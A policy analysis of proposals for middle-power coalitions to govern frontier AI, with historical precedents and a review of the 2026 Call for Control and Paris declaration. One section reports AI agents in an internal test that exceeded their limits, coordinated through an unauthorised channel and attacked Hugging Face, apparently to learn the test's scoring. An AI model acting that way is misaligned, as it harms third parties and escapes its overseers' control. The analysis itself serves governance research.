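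Chesterman and Hall (2026) reject that timetable in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*. Both worked on the UN advisory body that examined AI governance from 2023. They want an International Artificial Intelligence Agency that would support common standards for testing and incident reporting but would not license every model. They argue that a group of committed states could start it, because "waiting for unanimity would mean paralysis". Their candidates include Britain, France, Germany, India, Japan, Singapore and the Gulf states.

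Other supporters put more weight on the size of the group. Yoshua Bengio said in October 2025 that Canada was "too small by itself to have an influence" and should form partnerships (Hemmadi, 2025, *Bengio says Canada can't go it alone*). The former American diplomat Eileen Donahoe told a 2026 panel that middle powers and developing countries could shape AI safety through pooled resources, market influence and new kinds of regulation, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*.

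In June 2026, policy advisers and advocates discussed the idea at the British High Commission in Ottawa. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports the conversation without naming most of the speakers. Participants said middle powers could create an authority over AI companies that was separate from the United States and China. One adviser argued for a coalition because "nothing would happen" if Carney called for a pause in AI development now. Another had heard from staff at frontier companies who wanted middle powers to step in because they did not trust the American government to act in good faith. This second-hand account from unnamed people is weak evidence of how common the view is.

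Supporters disagree about what would lead other countries to join. Chesterman and Hall expect the agency to gain legitimacy as it operates. Snower and Twomey (2026), in *Coalition-Based Digital Governance in the Era of AI*, rely more on pressure and would back a coalition's rules with trade conditions and sanctions. They call a coalition a second-best solution for a world where global coordination is not feasible.

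An earlier Canadian proposal shows how much can depend on the fourth premise. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) suggested that a core group of countries could first adopt a protocol on severe AI risks. The protocol would license higher-risk AI, confine very high-risk work to an international laboratory and prohibit the most dangerous systems until they could be made safe. The aim was for every country to join eventually, because a single country outside the protocol could still endanger the rest. If the others never joined, the core group would have accepted the restrictions without removing the danger.

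### Four earlier coalitions

Governments have started with a limited group of countries before, in finance, arms control and energy. Four of these groups show how quickly willing countries can act and whether major powers follow.

#### The Financial Action Task Force

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) started in 1989 with the G7 states, the European Commission and eight other countries as members, according to LatestLaws' *Financial Action Task Force (FATF)*. It published its first 40 recommendations less than a year later, in April 1990. Russia and China joined in the 2000s, though FATF suspended Russia in February 2023, according to Hummingbird's *What is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF)*.

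Besides the grey list that once included the UAE, FATF keeps a "black list" of high-risk countries. It asks governments to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, and to make banks check customers from Myanmar more closely. According to the Swiss university EPFL, banks move their services away from a listed country, and businesses and politicians there then press their government to adopt FATF's rules.

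Many governments also respond to the milder grey list. It had 22 jurisdictions in June 2026, and in October FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). Iran and North Korea have stayed on the black list for years, which suggests that the pressure works poorly on governments willing to accept isolation.

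FATF's founders included the United States and most of the other large financial centres. Banks everywhere needed access to those centres, so they could not ignore a FATF listing. The same lists would have had far less effect coming from a group of small financial centres.

#### The Proliferation Security Initiative

In December 2002, Spanish forces stopped a ship carrying North Korean missiles to Yemen, but had to let it go because they had no legal ground to seize the cargo. The following year, the United States and ten other countries started the Proliferation Security Initiative to stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction and related goods. They agreed to use their existing laws to search suspect ships and aircraft, without creating a treaty, secretariat or common budget.

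More than 100 countries have since endorsed the initiative's principles. Russia endorsed them in 2004, but China has stayed out and questions the legality of the searches. The initiative's results are hard to measure because governments keep most operations secret. American officials credited the initiative with the seizure of nuclear equipment on its way to Libya in 2003, but another official said the seizure was a separate operation.

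#### The International Renewable Energy Agency

Germany led the founding of the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), whose supporters thought existing energy bodies neglected wind and solar power. In January 2009, 75 countries signed its statute, which came into force about eighteen months later. The United States signed in the first year, China and Russia joined later, and the agency now has about 170 members.

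IRENA collects data, advises governments and helps them plan projects. It cannot require members to build any renewable capacity, so joining commits a government to little. Members can also leave easily. President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw in January 2026.

#### The Ottawa landmine treaty

In 1996, talks that required consensus produced only limited restrictions on landmines. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, then invited governments to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a complete ban on anti-personnel mines. The final negotiation allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority, so no single country could block the text. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, and did not sign when the other countries refused them. 122 countries signed the ban fourteen months after Axworthy's invitation.

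Members of the landmine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and the number of countries that produce mines has fallen from over 50 to about a dozen. The United States, Russia and China never joined. Russia has laid mines on a large scale in Ukraine, and between December 2025 and February 2026 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the treaty because they feared a Russian attack. Finland later helped to lead the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. Its departure shows that a willing country can leave a treaty when a powerful neighbour stays outside it.

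The landmine treaty worked mainly by changing what its members' own armies did. Most members of an AI coalition would have no frontier model to give up, so the coalition's success would depend much more on influencing outsiders.

#### What the major powers did

| Coalition | Founding group | Later size | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FATF | 16 members, 1989 | About 40 members; over 200 jurisdictions in its network | Founder | Joined | Joined, suspended in 2023 |
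| Proliferation Security Initiative | 11 countries, 2003 | Over 100 countries | Founder | Never joined | Joined in 2004 |
| IRENA | 75 countries, 2009 | About 170 members | Joined early; ordered withdrawal in 2026 | Joined | Joined |
| Landmine treaty | 122 countries, 1997 | About 160 members | Never joined | Never joined | Never joined |

These cases support the second premise well. FATF wrote its first standards in under a year, and the landmine campaign took little more than a year to secure a strict treaty that the consensus talks had failed to produce.

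The precedents give much weaker support to the fourth premise. FATF set demanding rules and later gained China and Russia, but the United States was a member from the start. IRENA attracted all three powers by requiring very little of them. The landmine treaty is the only one of the four that combined strict rules with a start without the United States, and in almost thirty years the United States, China and Russia have all stayed out. An AI coalition that wanted mandatory tests without American support would most resemble the landmine treaty.

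### When a developer would comply

The third premise may matter more than the fourth, because a company can follow a coalition's rules even if its government never joins. A developer that cares only about money will comply if the profit it earns in the coalition's markets exceeds the cost of compliance and delay:

*share of revenue × total revenue × profit margin > compliance cost + delay cost*

In an invented example, a developer has $40 billion in annual revenue and keeps 30% of it as profit after paying to serve its customers. This leaves out the cost of training its models, because the developer would pay that whether or not it sold to the coalition. The coalition requires tests before release, which cost $400 million a year in staff, computing power and legal work, regardless of the coalition's size. Customers there also get each new model several weeks late, which reduces the developer's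 profit in the coalition by 10%.

| Invented figures, per year | Coalition with 3% of revenue | Coalition with 25% of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in the coalition | $1.2 billion | $10 billion |
| Profit in the coalition | $360 million | $3 billion |
| Compliance cost | $400 million | $400 million |
| Delay cost | $36 million | $300 million |
| Gain or loss from complying | Loss of $76 million | Gain of $2.3 billion |
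| Decision | Withdraw | Comply |

With these figures, the developer breaks even when about 3.7% of its revenue comes from the coalition. If tests delayed the release worldwide, the developer would lose 10% of its $12 billion total profit, or $1.2 billion, and the coalition would need to provide more than 13% of the developer's revenue. The larger coalition would still succeed, with the developer gaining $1.4 billion, but the smaller one would fail.

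Acting together would also lower the cost of compliance. Suppose the larger coalition consisted of ten countries, each with 2.5% of the developer's revenue. If every country required a separate $400 million test, each test would cost more than the $300 million of profit from that market, and the developer would do better to leave all ten. If the countries accepted one common test, the developer would have to pay for it only once to keep $3 billion of profit, and would have good reason to stay.

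A real company would consider more than one year's profit. It might refuse a cheap rule for fear that other governments would copy it, or follow an expensive one to avoid losing customers to a rival. A coalition's leverage would also vary between companies, since the same countries might provide 25% of one developer's sales and almost none of another's.

### Models that market access does not reach

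If a company trains a dangerous model and uses it only internally, the coalition has no product to keep out of its markets. The model could still escape control or help develop something worse. This gap is serious because some of the danger could come from AI that does AI research. According to Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic names such research as one of four areas that independent tests should cover.

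The coalition could try to close the gap by attaching its conditions to the company instead of the product, so that any developer that wanted to sell in member countries would have to test its internal models too. That would make compliance more expensive, and the coalition would have trouble checking whether a company in California had declared all of them.

Openly released models are even harder for a coalition to control. A developer outside the coalition that gives its model away may earn nothing in member countries, so it has no profit there to lose. *Philanthropy's Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution* (Harris and Deb, 2024) gives the example of hackers from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, whom Microsoft and OpenAI caught using their systems to improve cyberattacks. The companies could block those accounts, but the hackers could switch to an open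 model and run it in secret.

Bayer (2025) argues in *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance* that an international body can compel cooperation only if it controls a bottleneck. The International Monetary Fund controls loans, and ICANN, which coordinates internet addresses, can exclude a domain from the system. A coalition's bottleneck is its market. Bayer would use law to create a second bottleneck at the connections through which other software uses an advanced model. Providers would have to sign a contract with a new organisation, which could suspend their access if they broke its rules.

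Bayer's plan would cover more uses of AI than a rule on sales, but it would have much the same difficulty with someone running an open model privately. She also acknowledges that a disconnected superintelligent system could still cause harm through people.

### Objections and replies

#### The leading developers' home countries are absent

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, makes the most detailed case against using middle powers to influence frontier development. He argues that a developer can quickly ask Washington for help if it finds a foreign rule too burdensome. He thinks regulation through market access worked best when officials could introduce it quietly. Now the US government watches foreign technology rules closely, and European governments fear retaliation. Leicht adds that campaigns for international control have made American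 politicians more hostile to AI safety in general.

The industry does ask for such help. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Will Canada govern AI for the public good* cites 260 complaints that ten American technology lobby groups submitted to US trade negotiators. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), Washington could respond to a middle-power effort, even one about industrial AI instead of safety, by adding conditions to licences for advanced chips, tightening the terms of cloud contracts or using military partnerships to discourage governments from taking part.

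Supporters can point to Brookings' finding that access to the European market has changed how large American technology companies behave, and to the several American developers that signed the EU's code of practice. Leicht himself calls the code's safety chapter an effective tool, but he doubts whether the EU would enforce the code once it became expensive for a developer. The signatures do not settle this, because the companies signed before enforcement began.

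Middle powers could also use their position in the supply chain to protect themselves. Europe, Japan and South Korea make lithography machines, memory chips and materials that American AI companies need. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) recommends finding such chokepoints because they are valuable in almost every future it considers. But Brookings warns against using them to apply pressure, and Leicht says that withholding the goods to stop AI development would be economically suicidal. A more realistic use of these chokepoints is to make Washington hesitate before retaliating.

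A coalition is therefore still possible without the host countries, but it is limited in what it can ask for. Tests and incident reports are a small burden for a large developer compared with losing access to the European and Japanese markets. A demand to stop training a model that the US government considered vital to national security would almost certainly fail. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, concludes that Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead on preventing a loss of control over AI, but needs the United States and China on board. Chesterman and Hall agree that both countries are indispensable in the long run, but would start without them.

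#### Rules may drive companies elsewhere

A company might move, or threaten to move, to a country with weaker rules. Harris and Deb recount that in 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI threatened to remove the company's products from Europe if the AI Act made it disclose copyrighted training material. Thierry Breton, the EU's commissioner for the internal market, refused to give in, and Altman later withdrew the threat. Harris and Deb conclude that governments have to regulate together, because companies can pressure each one separately by threatening to leave.

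A company cannot avoid a rule by relocating if the rule depends on where it sells. A developer that left Paris for Dubai would still have to pass the coalition's test before offering its model in France. Relocation is a greater risk when a law regulates research and training inside a country, or when a developer has few customers in the coalition. The coalition could apply the same test to everyone who sells in its member countries, so that its own companies are not put at a disadvantage.

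#### Rival blocs may harden

A new coalition would join several existing efforts to govern AI. Schoemaker (2026) argues in *The Politics of Inevitability* that American, Chinese and UN-led models of governance already compete for influence over the rest of the world and narrow the choices of states with limited capacity. The journal article *Digital Disintegration* describes "techno-blocs", selective alliances that coordinate AI policy outside established institutions and replace common rules with competition between groups.

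The United States has considered making countries choose between Pax Silica and competing initiatives. According to Brookings, Reuters reported in August 2026 on a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories of an American statement on AI. The letter would tell them that they could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The apparent target was China's WAICO, but the draft does not name China, so it could also apply to a group led by Canada or France. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

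A coalition can reduce this danger by letting its members belong to other groups and publishing its test methods for anyone to use. Openness has some precedent. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that initiatives led by Canada, Britain, France, the Netherlands and South Korea have tended to admit non-Western states, including China. But if the United States demands exclusivity, the coalition's openness cannot prevent a split, because some governments would probably leave to protect their supply of chips.

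#### Excluded countries may reject the result

Jordan Ryan's article criticises Amodei's plan for a coalition of democracies, but its main points apply to any small group. Excluded countries might not follow rules they had no part in writing, and members could not see what was happening inside those countries. Poor countries with weak health systems and cyber defences are among the most exposed to AI-assisted attacks, yet Amodei's plan includes them only as recipients of benefits. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) likewise finds a "glaring absence" of Global Majority leadership in most efforts so far.

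FATF's standards spread to countries that had no part in writing them, but an AI coalition would have much less to withhold from outsiders. So it would be safer to include some developing countries from the beginning, with a vote on the tests and money for their own evaluators. Chesterman and Hall want the agency to be globally representative, but the countries they list as likely to start it are mostly wealthy, apart from India, and none are in Africa or Latin America.

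Including every country would not guarantee success either. Ryan acknowledges that talks on inspecting biological weapons programmes collapsed in 2001, after years of work, when the United States rejected the draft. He concludes that work on designing inspections should start early, but supporters of a coalition could reasonably argue from the same case that the whole effort should not depend on one government's approval.

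#### Companies may withhold their products

A developer that decides not to comply can stop serving the coalition. Its customers there would lose access to the best models, and hospitals or businesses might suffer badly because of a rule that did not make those models any safer. Governments could come under pressure to grant exemptions within weeks.

The harm from a developer's withdrawal would depend on what Winter-Levy and colleagues call the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and open or cheaper alternatives. The threat to withdraw would be weak if the gap were small, because users could switch to another model, but a large gap would make it very hard for the coalition to hold out. The cheapest substitutes might also be untested Chinese open models, which would leave citizens less protected than before.

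The coalition could make developers less likely to withdraw by keeping delays short. For example, it could promise that a model may go on sale after six weeks if the testers have not found a serious danger. Public purchasing could also give developers a reason to stay. Brookings wants middle powers to make binding promises to buy from one another in areas such as hospitals and electricity grids, mainly to create customers for their own technology. A coalition could offer similar contracts to any developer that passed its tests.

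Some researchers would go further and have middle powers build their own frontier models. The Paris Peace Forum's *A blueprint for multinational advanced AI development* proposes that "AI bridge powers" pool computing power, talent and data. According to the paper, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. Uppsala University (2026) adds that a small group of countries could start the partnership and share its costs, access and main decisions.

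Leicht supports a similar idea, despite his doubts about regulating foreign developers. In an interview with Tom Reed, he put the cost at about $500 billion over four years for a group of allied democracies. That is about $125 billion a year, compared with the more than $700 billion that Brookings expects five American companies to spend in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure. A shared model would give the coalition an alternative if American companies withdrew, but it would take years to build and might add another competitor to the race that many supporters of common rules want to slow.

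### An open coalition or a closed club

In an open coalition, any country that adopts the rules can join, and a foreign company can sell in member countries if its model passes the test, whether or not its own government is a member. Members of a closed club also punish countries that have not joined by restricting trade with them, so a company may lose access to the market because of what its government does. The 2023 proposal to certify countries' AI oversight is an example of a closed club.

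*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* describes one of the most forceful versions. Members would ban imports of AI services from non-members and stop exporting AI hardware and software to them. If an outsider continued with dangerous research, the penalties would rise from targeted sanctions to broad embargoes and then complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could treat the research as an armed attack and claim a right to self-defence. All members would impose each penalty together so that the target could not easily retaliate against any one of them.

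The agreement would take effect once its signatories had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. The EU, Japan, Britain, Canada and South Korea together produce more than a quarter of world output at market exchange rates, but have only about 9% of the population. The population condition means that a group of rich middle powers could not start the plan without at least one very populous developing country. The EU and India together would just meet both conditions.

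The club's main advantage is that it gives governments a reason to join. In an open coalition, a country can stay out while its companies still sell to members and its people still benefit from safer models. Under the club's rules, a country would lose more by staying out as each new member joined. The plan's supporters hope that one superpower would eventually join to weaken the other, leaving its rival almost alone outside the club.

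Reaching that point would be very difficult. As under the 2023 certification plan, the first members would lose most of the leading AI services, and any of them could gain by leaving in exchange for better access. Leicht criticises on the same grounds a similar plan by the organisations Conjecture and ControlAI, which he praises for being honest about what influencing the superpowers would take. A threat of self-defence would also deter governments that wanted only common tests, and could raise the risk of war.

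Supporters cite the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent for trade restrictions because it bars members from trading the most dangerous chemicals with non-members. But those chemicals are a small part of world trade, and the United States ratified the Convention before it took effect. Members would lose far more by cutting off AI services that most offices use, against the wishes of the country that supplies them.

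A product test that applies equally to every company would also be easier to defend under international trade rules, which generally require countries to treat their trading partners alike. The coalition could begin with this test and wait until it represented a much larger share of developers' revenue before deciding whether to penalise countries that stayed out. It would have to keep the two measures separate from the start, because American and Chinese companies would have less reason to submit their models if they expected the coalition to exclude them anyway.

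## September to December 2026: what the coalitions have agreed

In the autumn of 2026, groups of willing countries signed two declarations on frontier models. About 30 countries had supported the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by early November. The Paris call for AI safety and security is more detailed, and nine governments and several AI companies had signed it by 10 November. Both are political declarations, so they are not legally binding.

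### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the Call on 21 September, during the UN General Assembly in New York. Over the summer, AI agents had gained access to other organisations' computers without permission.

One of the best-known cases was the attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In July, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking abilities internally, with some safeguards switched off, when the agents went beyond their assigned limits. Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) summarises an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks. About 1,200 agents meant to work separately communicated through an unauthorised message space, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. The investigators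 concluded that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test's automatic scoring worked.

The signatories make three requests, according to the full text in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026):

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols that include mandatory testing before deployment. Independent evaluators should have enough access to assess the risks.
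2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in all regions have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution. It would set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross certain thresholds of capability.

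The tests are "mandatory" only in a weak sense. The signatories ask companies to include them in their own protocols but do not promise to pass laws requiring them, so a company could make a test compulsory for its staff and drop it a year later. Canada, which has no law on frontier models, could sign without having to write one.

Testing before deployment would also not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents carried it out during OpenAI's internal tests. The request for shared incident reports is more relevant to that case. OpenAI halted the tests on 19 July, linked its agents to the attack the next day and told the public on 21 July. Other developers could have used the warning to check their own test systems, and a shared reporting system would let them receive such warnings even when a company preferred to stay silent.

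The proposed institution has the most ambitious functions, but the signatories ask the UN only to "explore" it. Verification would require access to developers' models or records. To call states together at the right moment, somebody would have to define a capability threshold, such as the ability to carry out AI research without human help, and measure whether a model had reached it. In *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), Stubb went a little further and urged UN members to take steps towards international bodies with these functions. Støre said that development of the most advanced models must go no faster than people can keep it under control.

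The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, welcomed the Call, according to TradeArabia's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). Experts in Norway were less positive, and Professor Morten Goodwin told the public broadcaster NRK that it had no real power (Eriksen (2026), in *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop*). That is a fair description of its legal effect, but its main use so far has been to show which governments are willing to publicly support testing and oversight.

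### How many countries signed the Call

Press reports gave between 20 and 22 signatories at the launch. The official list of 21 September has 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland accounts for the difference, because both its president and its prime minister signed. The 20 countries were:

- in Europe: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain;
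- elsewhere: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the UAE.

BNN Bloomberg also counted 20 countries, but dated the statement to 22 September, when the Dutch government published its copy. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission that day. Another country may have joined overnight, or Stanciuc may have counted Finland's two leaders separately.

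The UAE's foreign minister, Sheikh Abdullah bin Zayed Al Nahyan, signed at the launch, so the UAE has supported mandatory testing and the study of an international institution. These positions are more specific than anything its AI minister, Omar Al Olama, had asked for since 2023. Kazakhstan's signature is also unusual, because it belongs to both China's WAICO and the American-led Pax Silica.

The list grew quickly at first. France joined on 23 September, and two days later Norway's official list had 26 countries, according to Perspektif. The United States, China, Britain, Italy and Poland were not on it. The Commission president's signature did not commit every EU member. By 2 November about 30 countries had signed, according to Teraz.sk's *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (2026), an article on Norway's appeal to the EU to focus on concrete results.

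In November 2023 the United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments agreed that they needed to cooperate to understand and manage the risks of advanced models. Its signatories did not request mandatory tests or a new institution. The Call is more demanding, and neither country signed it.

### The Security Council meeting and American opposition

President Trump rejected a "globalist scheme" for AI on 22 September, the day after the launch. His government objected to international control but not to all testing, since it had already arranged early access to leading models for its own agencies.

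The Security Council met on AI the following day and heard from Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI. The governments that signed the Paris call in November listed the meeting among the efforts that had prepared the ground for cooperation, but cited no Council decision.

The Council can adopt decisions that bind all UN members, such as an order to report serious AI incidents, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto them. No country has a veto in the General Assembly, which could create an AI institution by resolution, as it created the scientific panel. But the Assembly could not force any country to let inspectors in. Supporters of the Call could therefore set up a UN body without American consent, but they could not give it power over American companies.

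Britain had not joined the Call by late September, although its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's G20 presidency. A country that hopes to mediate may prefer not to sign a text that Washington dislikes. Britain signed the Paris call less than two months later.

### The Paris call for AI safety and security

The French presidency (Élysée) published the declaration on 9 November as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Companies and civil society groups signed it alongside governments, whereas only political leaders had signed the Call for Control. The first list of signatories is in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), and a later list is in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

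| Signatories | First list, 9 November | Dutch list, 10 November |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | The same six, plus Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom |
| Companies | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Sakana AI, Hugging Face, Black Forest Labs, Synthesia, Domyn | The same companies except Sakana AI |
| Civil society | LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect, Ifri | None listed |

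The Dutch government did not explain why its list leaves out Sakana AI and the civil society groups. It may have used a different format.

The first six governments had all signed the Call for Control too. Germany, Australia, Singapore and the UAE had signed the Call but were not on either list for the Paris declaration. The lists cover only the first two days, and the declaration remains open to new signatures, so the absence of these four governments is only weak evidence that they objected to the text.

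Only a few of the ten companies build frontier models. Black Forest Labs makes image generators, and Synthesia makes videos with artificial presenters. Hugging Face mainly hosts models that others built. The signatures of Anthropic and OpenAI matter most for the dangers the declaration covers.

The published versions differ by one word. In the French and Dutch texts, the signatories call for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification. The Canadian text omits "verification". The word appears in the introduction, so omitting it does not change the commitments, but verification is one of the main functions that supporters of the Call want an international institution to perform.

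#### Common evaluations and published results

In the first commitment, governments, researchers and developers promise to create a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They will build on existing frameworks and support the new one with common technical standards, tools and methods. They give priority to cyberattacks, to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and to models that act against their developers' intentions or escape control.

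These priorities closely match the European Union's code of practice, which also covers harmful manipulation. OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies have already agreed to test for the risks in the code. Adapting the European procedures for countries with different laws would probably be the quickest way to produce a common framework. But American officials might regard the result as European regulation under another name, and Chinese developers would have had no part in it.

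The signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. The repository could contain benchmarks, risk assessments, stress-test results, and protocols for red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a model to find its weaknesses. A standard format would help a regulator in a small country see at once whether two evaluators used the same tools and the same number of attempts.

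A serious weakness of the repository is that its most useful results may be the least suitable for publication. Suppose institutes test whether ten models will help with biological weapons, and two give dangerous advice. If the institutes publish only the eight harmless results, a reader could conclude that the whole industry is safe. The institutes could reduce this problem by listing every test they run and marking the results they withhold. Governments would then know which results to ask for through a confidential channel.

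Publishing the tests themselves could also make scores less reliable. Developers train models on text from the internet, so questions in a public repository could end up in the training data. A model might then score well because it had memorised the answers. The repository could publish examples and scoring methods, while the institutes kept the actual questions private and replaced them regularly.

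#### Accountability under national authorities

The second commitment has the strictest wording in the declaration. The signatories promise "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities have established or recognised. Those authorities would supervise the models throughout their existence, with help from independent evaluators.

How much this commitment requires depends on the country. The EU's AI Office can already enforce duties on developers in France, Finland and the Netherlands, but Canada and Britain have no regulator with comparable powers over frontier models. In a country without standards, a developer could keep its promise without doing anything new. For the commitment to mean the same in Canada and Britain as in the EU, both countries would have to adopt or recognise standards and give an authority the power to supervise compliance.

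The governments also recognise that their laws should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage in another country. If an American model shut down a hospital in Lyon, for example, the victims would need to know whether they could sue the developer, the company that deployed the model, or both. The declaration leaves liability to national law.

Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with existing arrangements. Scott (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, accurately describes this as permitting "some independent testing". A company could decide that a particular test was disproportionate, and no outside body would review its decision.

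Developers also promise to install mechanisms for shutting down the models they control, including during training and internal use. This covers more than a rule on sales, which cannot apply to a model that a company never releases. It is relevant to cases like the attack on Hugging Face, where OpenAI had to stop its own tests. But the companies do not say when they would use the mechanisms or let a government order them to do so.

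The words "within their control" also exclude open models that other people have downloaded. Mistral, for example, can stop its own service but cannot switch off a copy of its weights on someone else's computer. The developers acknowledge the danger of abliteration, a technique that alters a model's weights so that it stops refusing harmful requests. They want to address it while preserving the benefits of open models for research and innovation, but they have not agreed on any specific measures.

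#### Incident reports and early warnings

The third commitment covers information sharing, reporting and early warning systems. The signatories consider rapid alerts essential to stopping a failure from spreading, and want to build them on existing arrangements for incidents such as cyberattacks. Companies, governments or both could send the alerts.

The details are more cautious than the opening promise. The signatories recognise the value of agreeing on how to classify incidents and of sharing timely information about serious cyberattacks and losses of control, including warning signs that appear before any serious harm. They will also explore whether a new cooperation mechanism would help and what it should cover, but they do not promise to create one.

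A common classification would be useful even without a new organisation. The three American state laws do not treat the theft of a model's weights as a reportable incident if nobody is hurt. If the Paris signatories agreed that every such theft was serious, a participating company could still warn Canada and Japan. Companies would have to agree to such warnings in advance, because lawyers often advise a company to say as little as possible while it investigates.

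Governments make a firmer promise to whistleblowers. They commit to offer secure and confidential channels to employees and others who reasonably suspect a systemic risk, and to protect them from legal or professional retaliation. This could matter a great deal because employees may learn about a dangerous internal model long before a regulator does. The promise would protect someone in California less than someone in Paris, since a foreign government cannot stop an American employer from dismissing staff in the United States.

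### What the signatories left out

None of the commitments in the Paris call has a deadline, a budget or a penalty. The table shows who would have to carry out each one and how an outsider could check whether they had.

| Commitment | Responsible body | How an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Common evaluation framework | None named; existing networks may help | See whether governments publish it and use it |
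| Standard results and shared repository | No host named | See whether it exists and which tests it contains |
| Compliance with safety standards | National authorities | Read the authorities' decisions and reports |
| Disclosure and outside evaluation | Developers | Read the documents that accompany each model |
| Shutdown mechanisms | Developers | Difficult without an independent test |
| Early warnings | None named | Difficult, because many warnings would be confidential |
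| Channels for whistleblowers | Governments | See whether each government has opened one |

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacks means of enforcement. Scott likewise found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments, or how well they could work without wider support.

Declarations normally lack penalties, and a voluntary text can still lead to binding rules, as the Basel Committee's standards have. The lack of deadlines is a more serious defect because deadlines would be easy to add. Bank supervisors agree on a date for each Basel standard, so they know when they are late. Without such a date, France or Canada can say for years that it is still working on the common framework.

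The repository and the whistleblower channels are the best early signs because both are cheap, need no American or Chinese approval, and are easy for the public to see. If the signatories have set up neither by the end of 2027, it would be hard to believe that they could run a joint system for testing models before release.

### The network that would compare the tests

The Paris call mentions one body that could help with the technical work, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. This network of government institutes began in San Francisco in 2024. Its members compare methods, write guidance and run joint tests, but the network does not approve models. In a joint test, several institutes carry out similar evaluations and study why their results differ.

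In the first exercise, a pilot in November 2024, institutes from the United States, Britain and Singapore tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, on answering from a given text without inventing facts, and on performance in several languages. They found that small differences in method could affect the results, even for the same model.

Singapore led the second exercise, with institutes from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Britain. They tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Farsi and Telugu. They used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts to check for five kinds of failure:

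- violations of privacy;
- help with violent crime;
- help with non-violent crime;
- violations of intellectual property;
- weakness against jailbreaks.

Human reviewers and another AI model judged the answers, and they did not always agree. The strength of the models' safeguards varied between languages and kinds of harm. The institutes concluded that evaluators need translations that fit the local culture and clearer instructions for human reviewers. This is good evidence for involving countries such as Kenya in the tests themselves, because a model that passes in English may still be unsafe in Kiswahili.

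The third exercise, in July 2025, examined agents. Singapore led tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led tests on cyberattacks. The institutes tested both open and closed models on tasks from public benchmarks. Because agent testing was so new, the institutes focused more on problems of method than on the models' scores.

These exercises are useful preparation for the common framework, but pre-release evaluation would be more demanding. The institutes didn't need any company's permission to test the open models, and most of the harms in the second exercise were much less severe than a biological attack. To allow pre-release evaluation, a frontier developer would have to trust the institutes with an unreleased model, and the institutes would have to finish in weeks, which is much faster than the network has worked so far.

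Its membership is also a poor match for the Paris call. Of the nine governments on the Dutch list, only Canada, France, Japan and Britain sent their own institutes to the network's launch, though the European Commission also took part. The United States helped found the network but did not sign the declaration, and the other members would struggle to make the Paris commitments part of the network's official work against American wishes. They could still use the network's methods in a smaller group.

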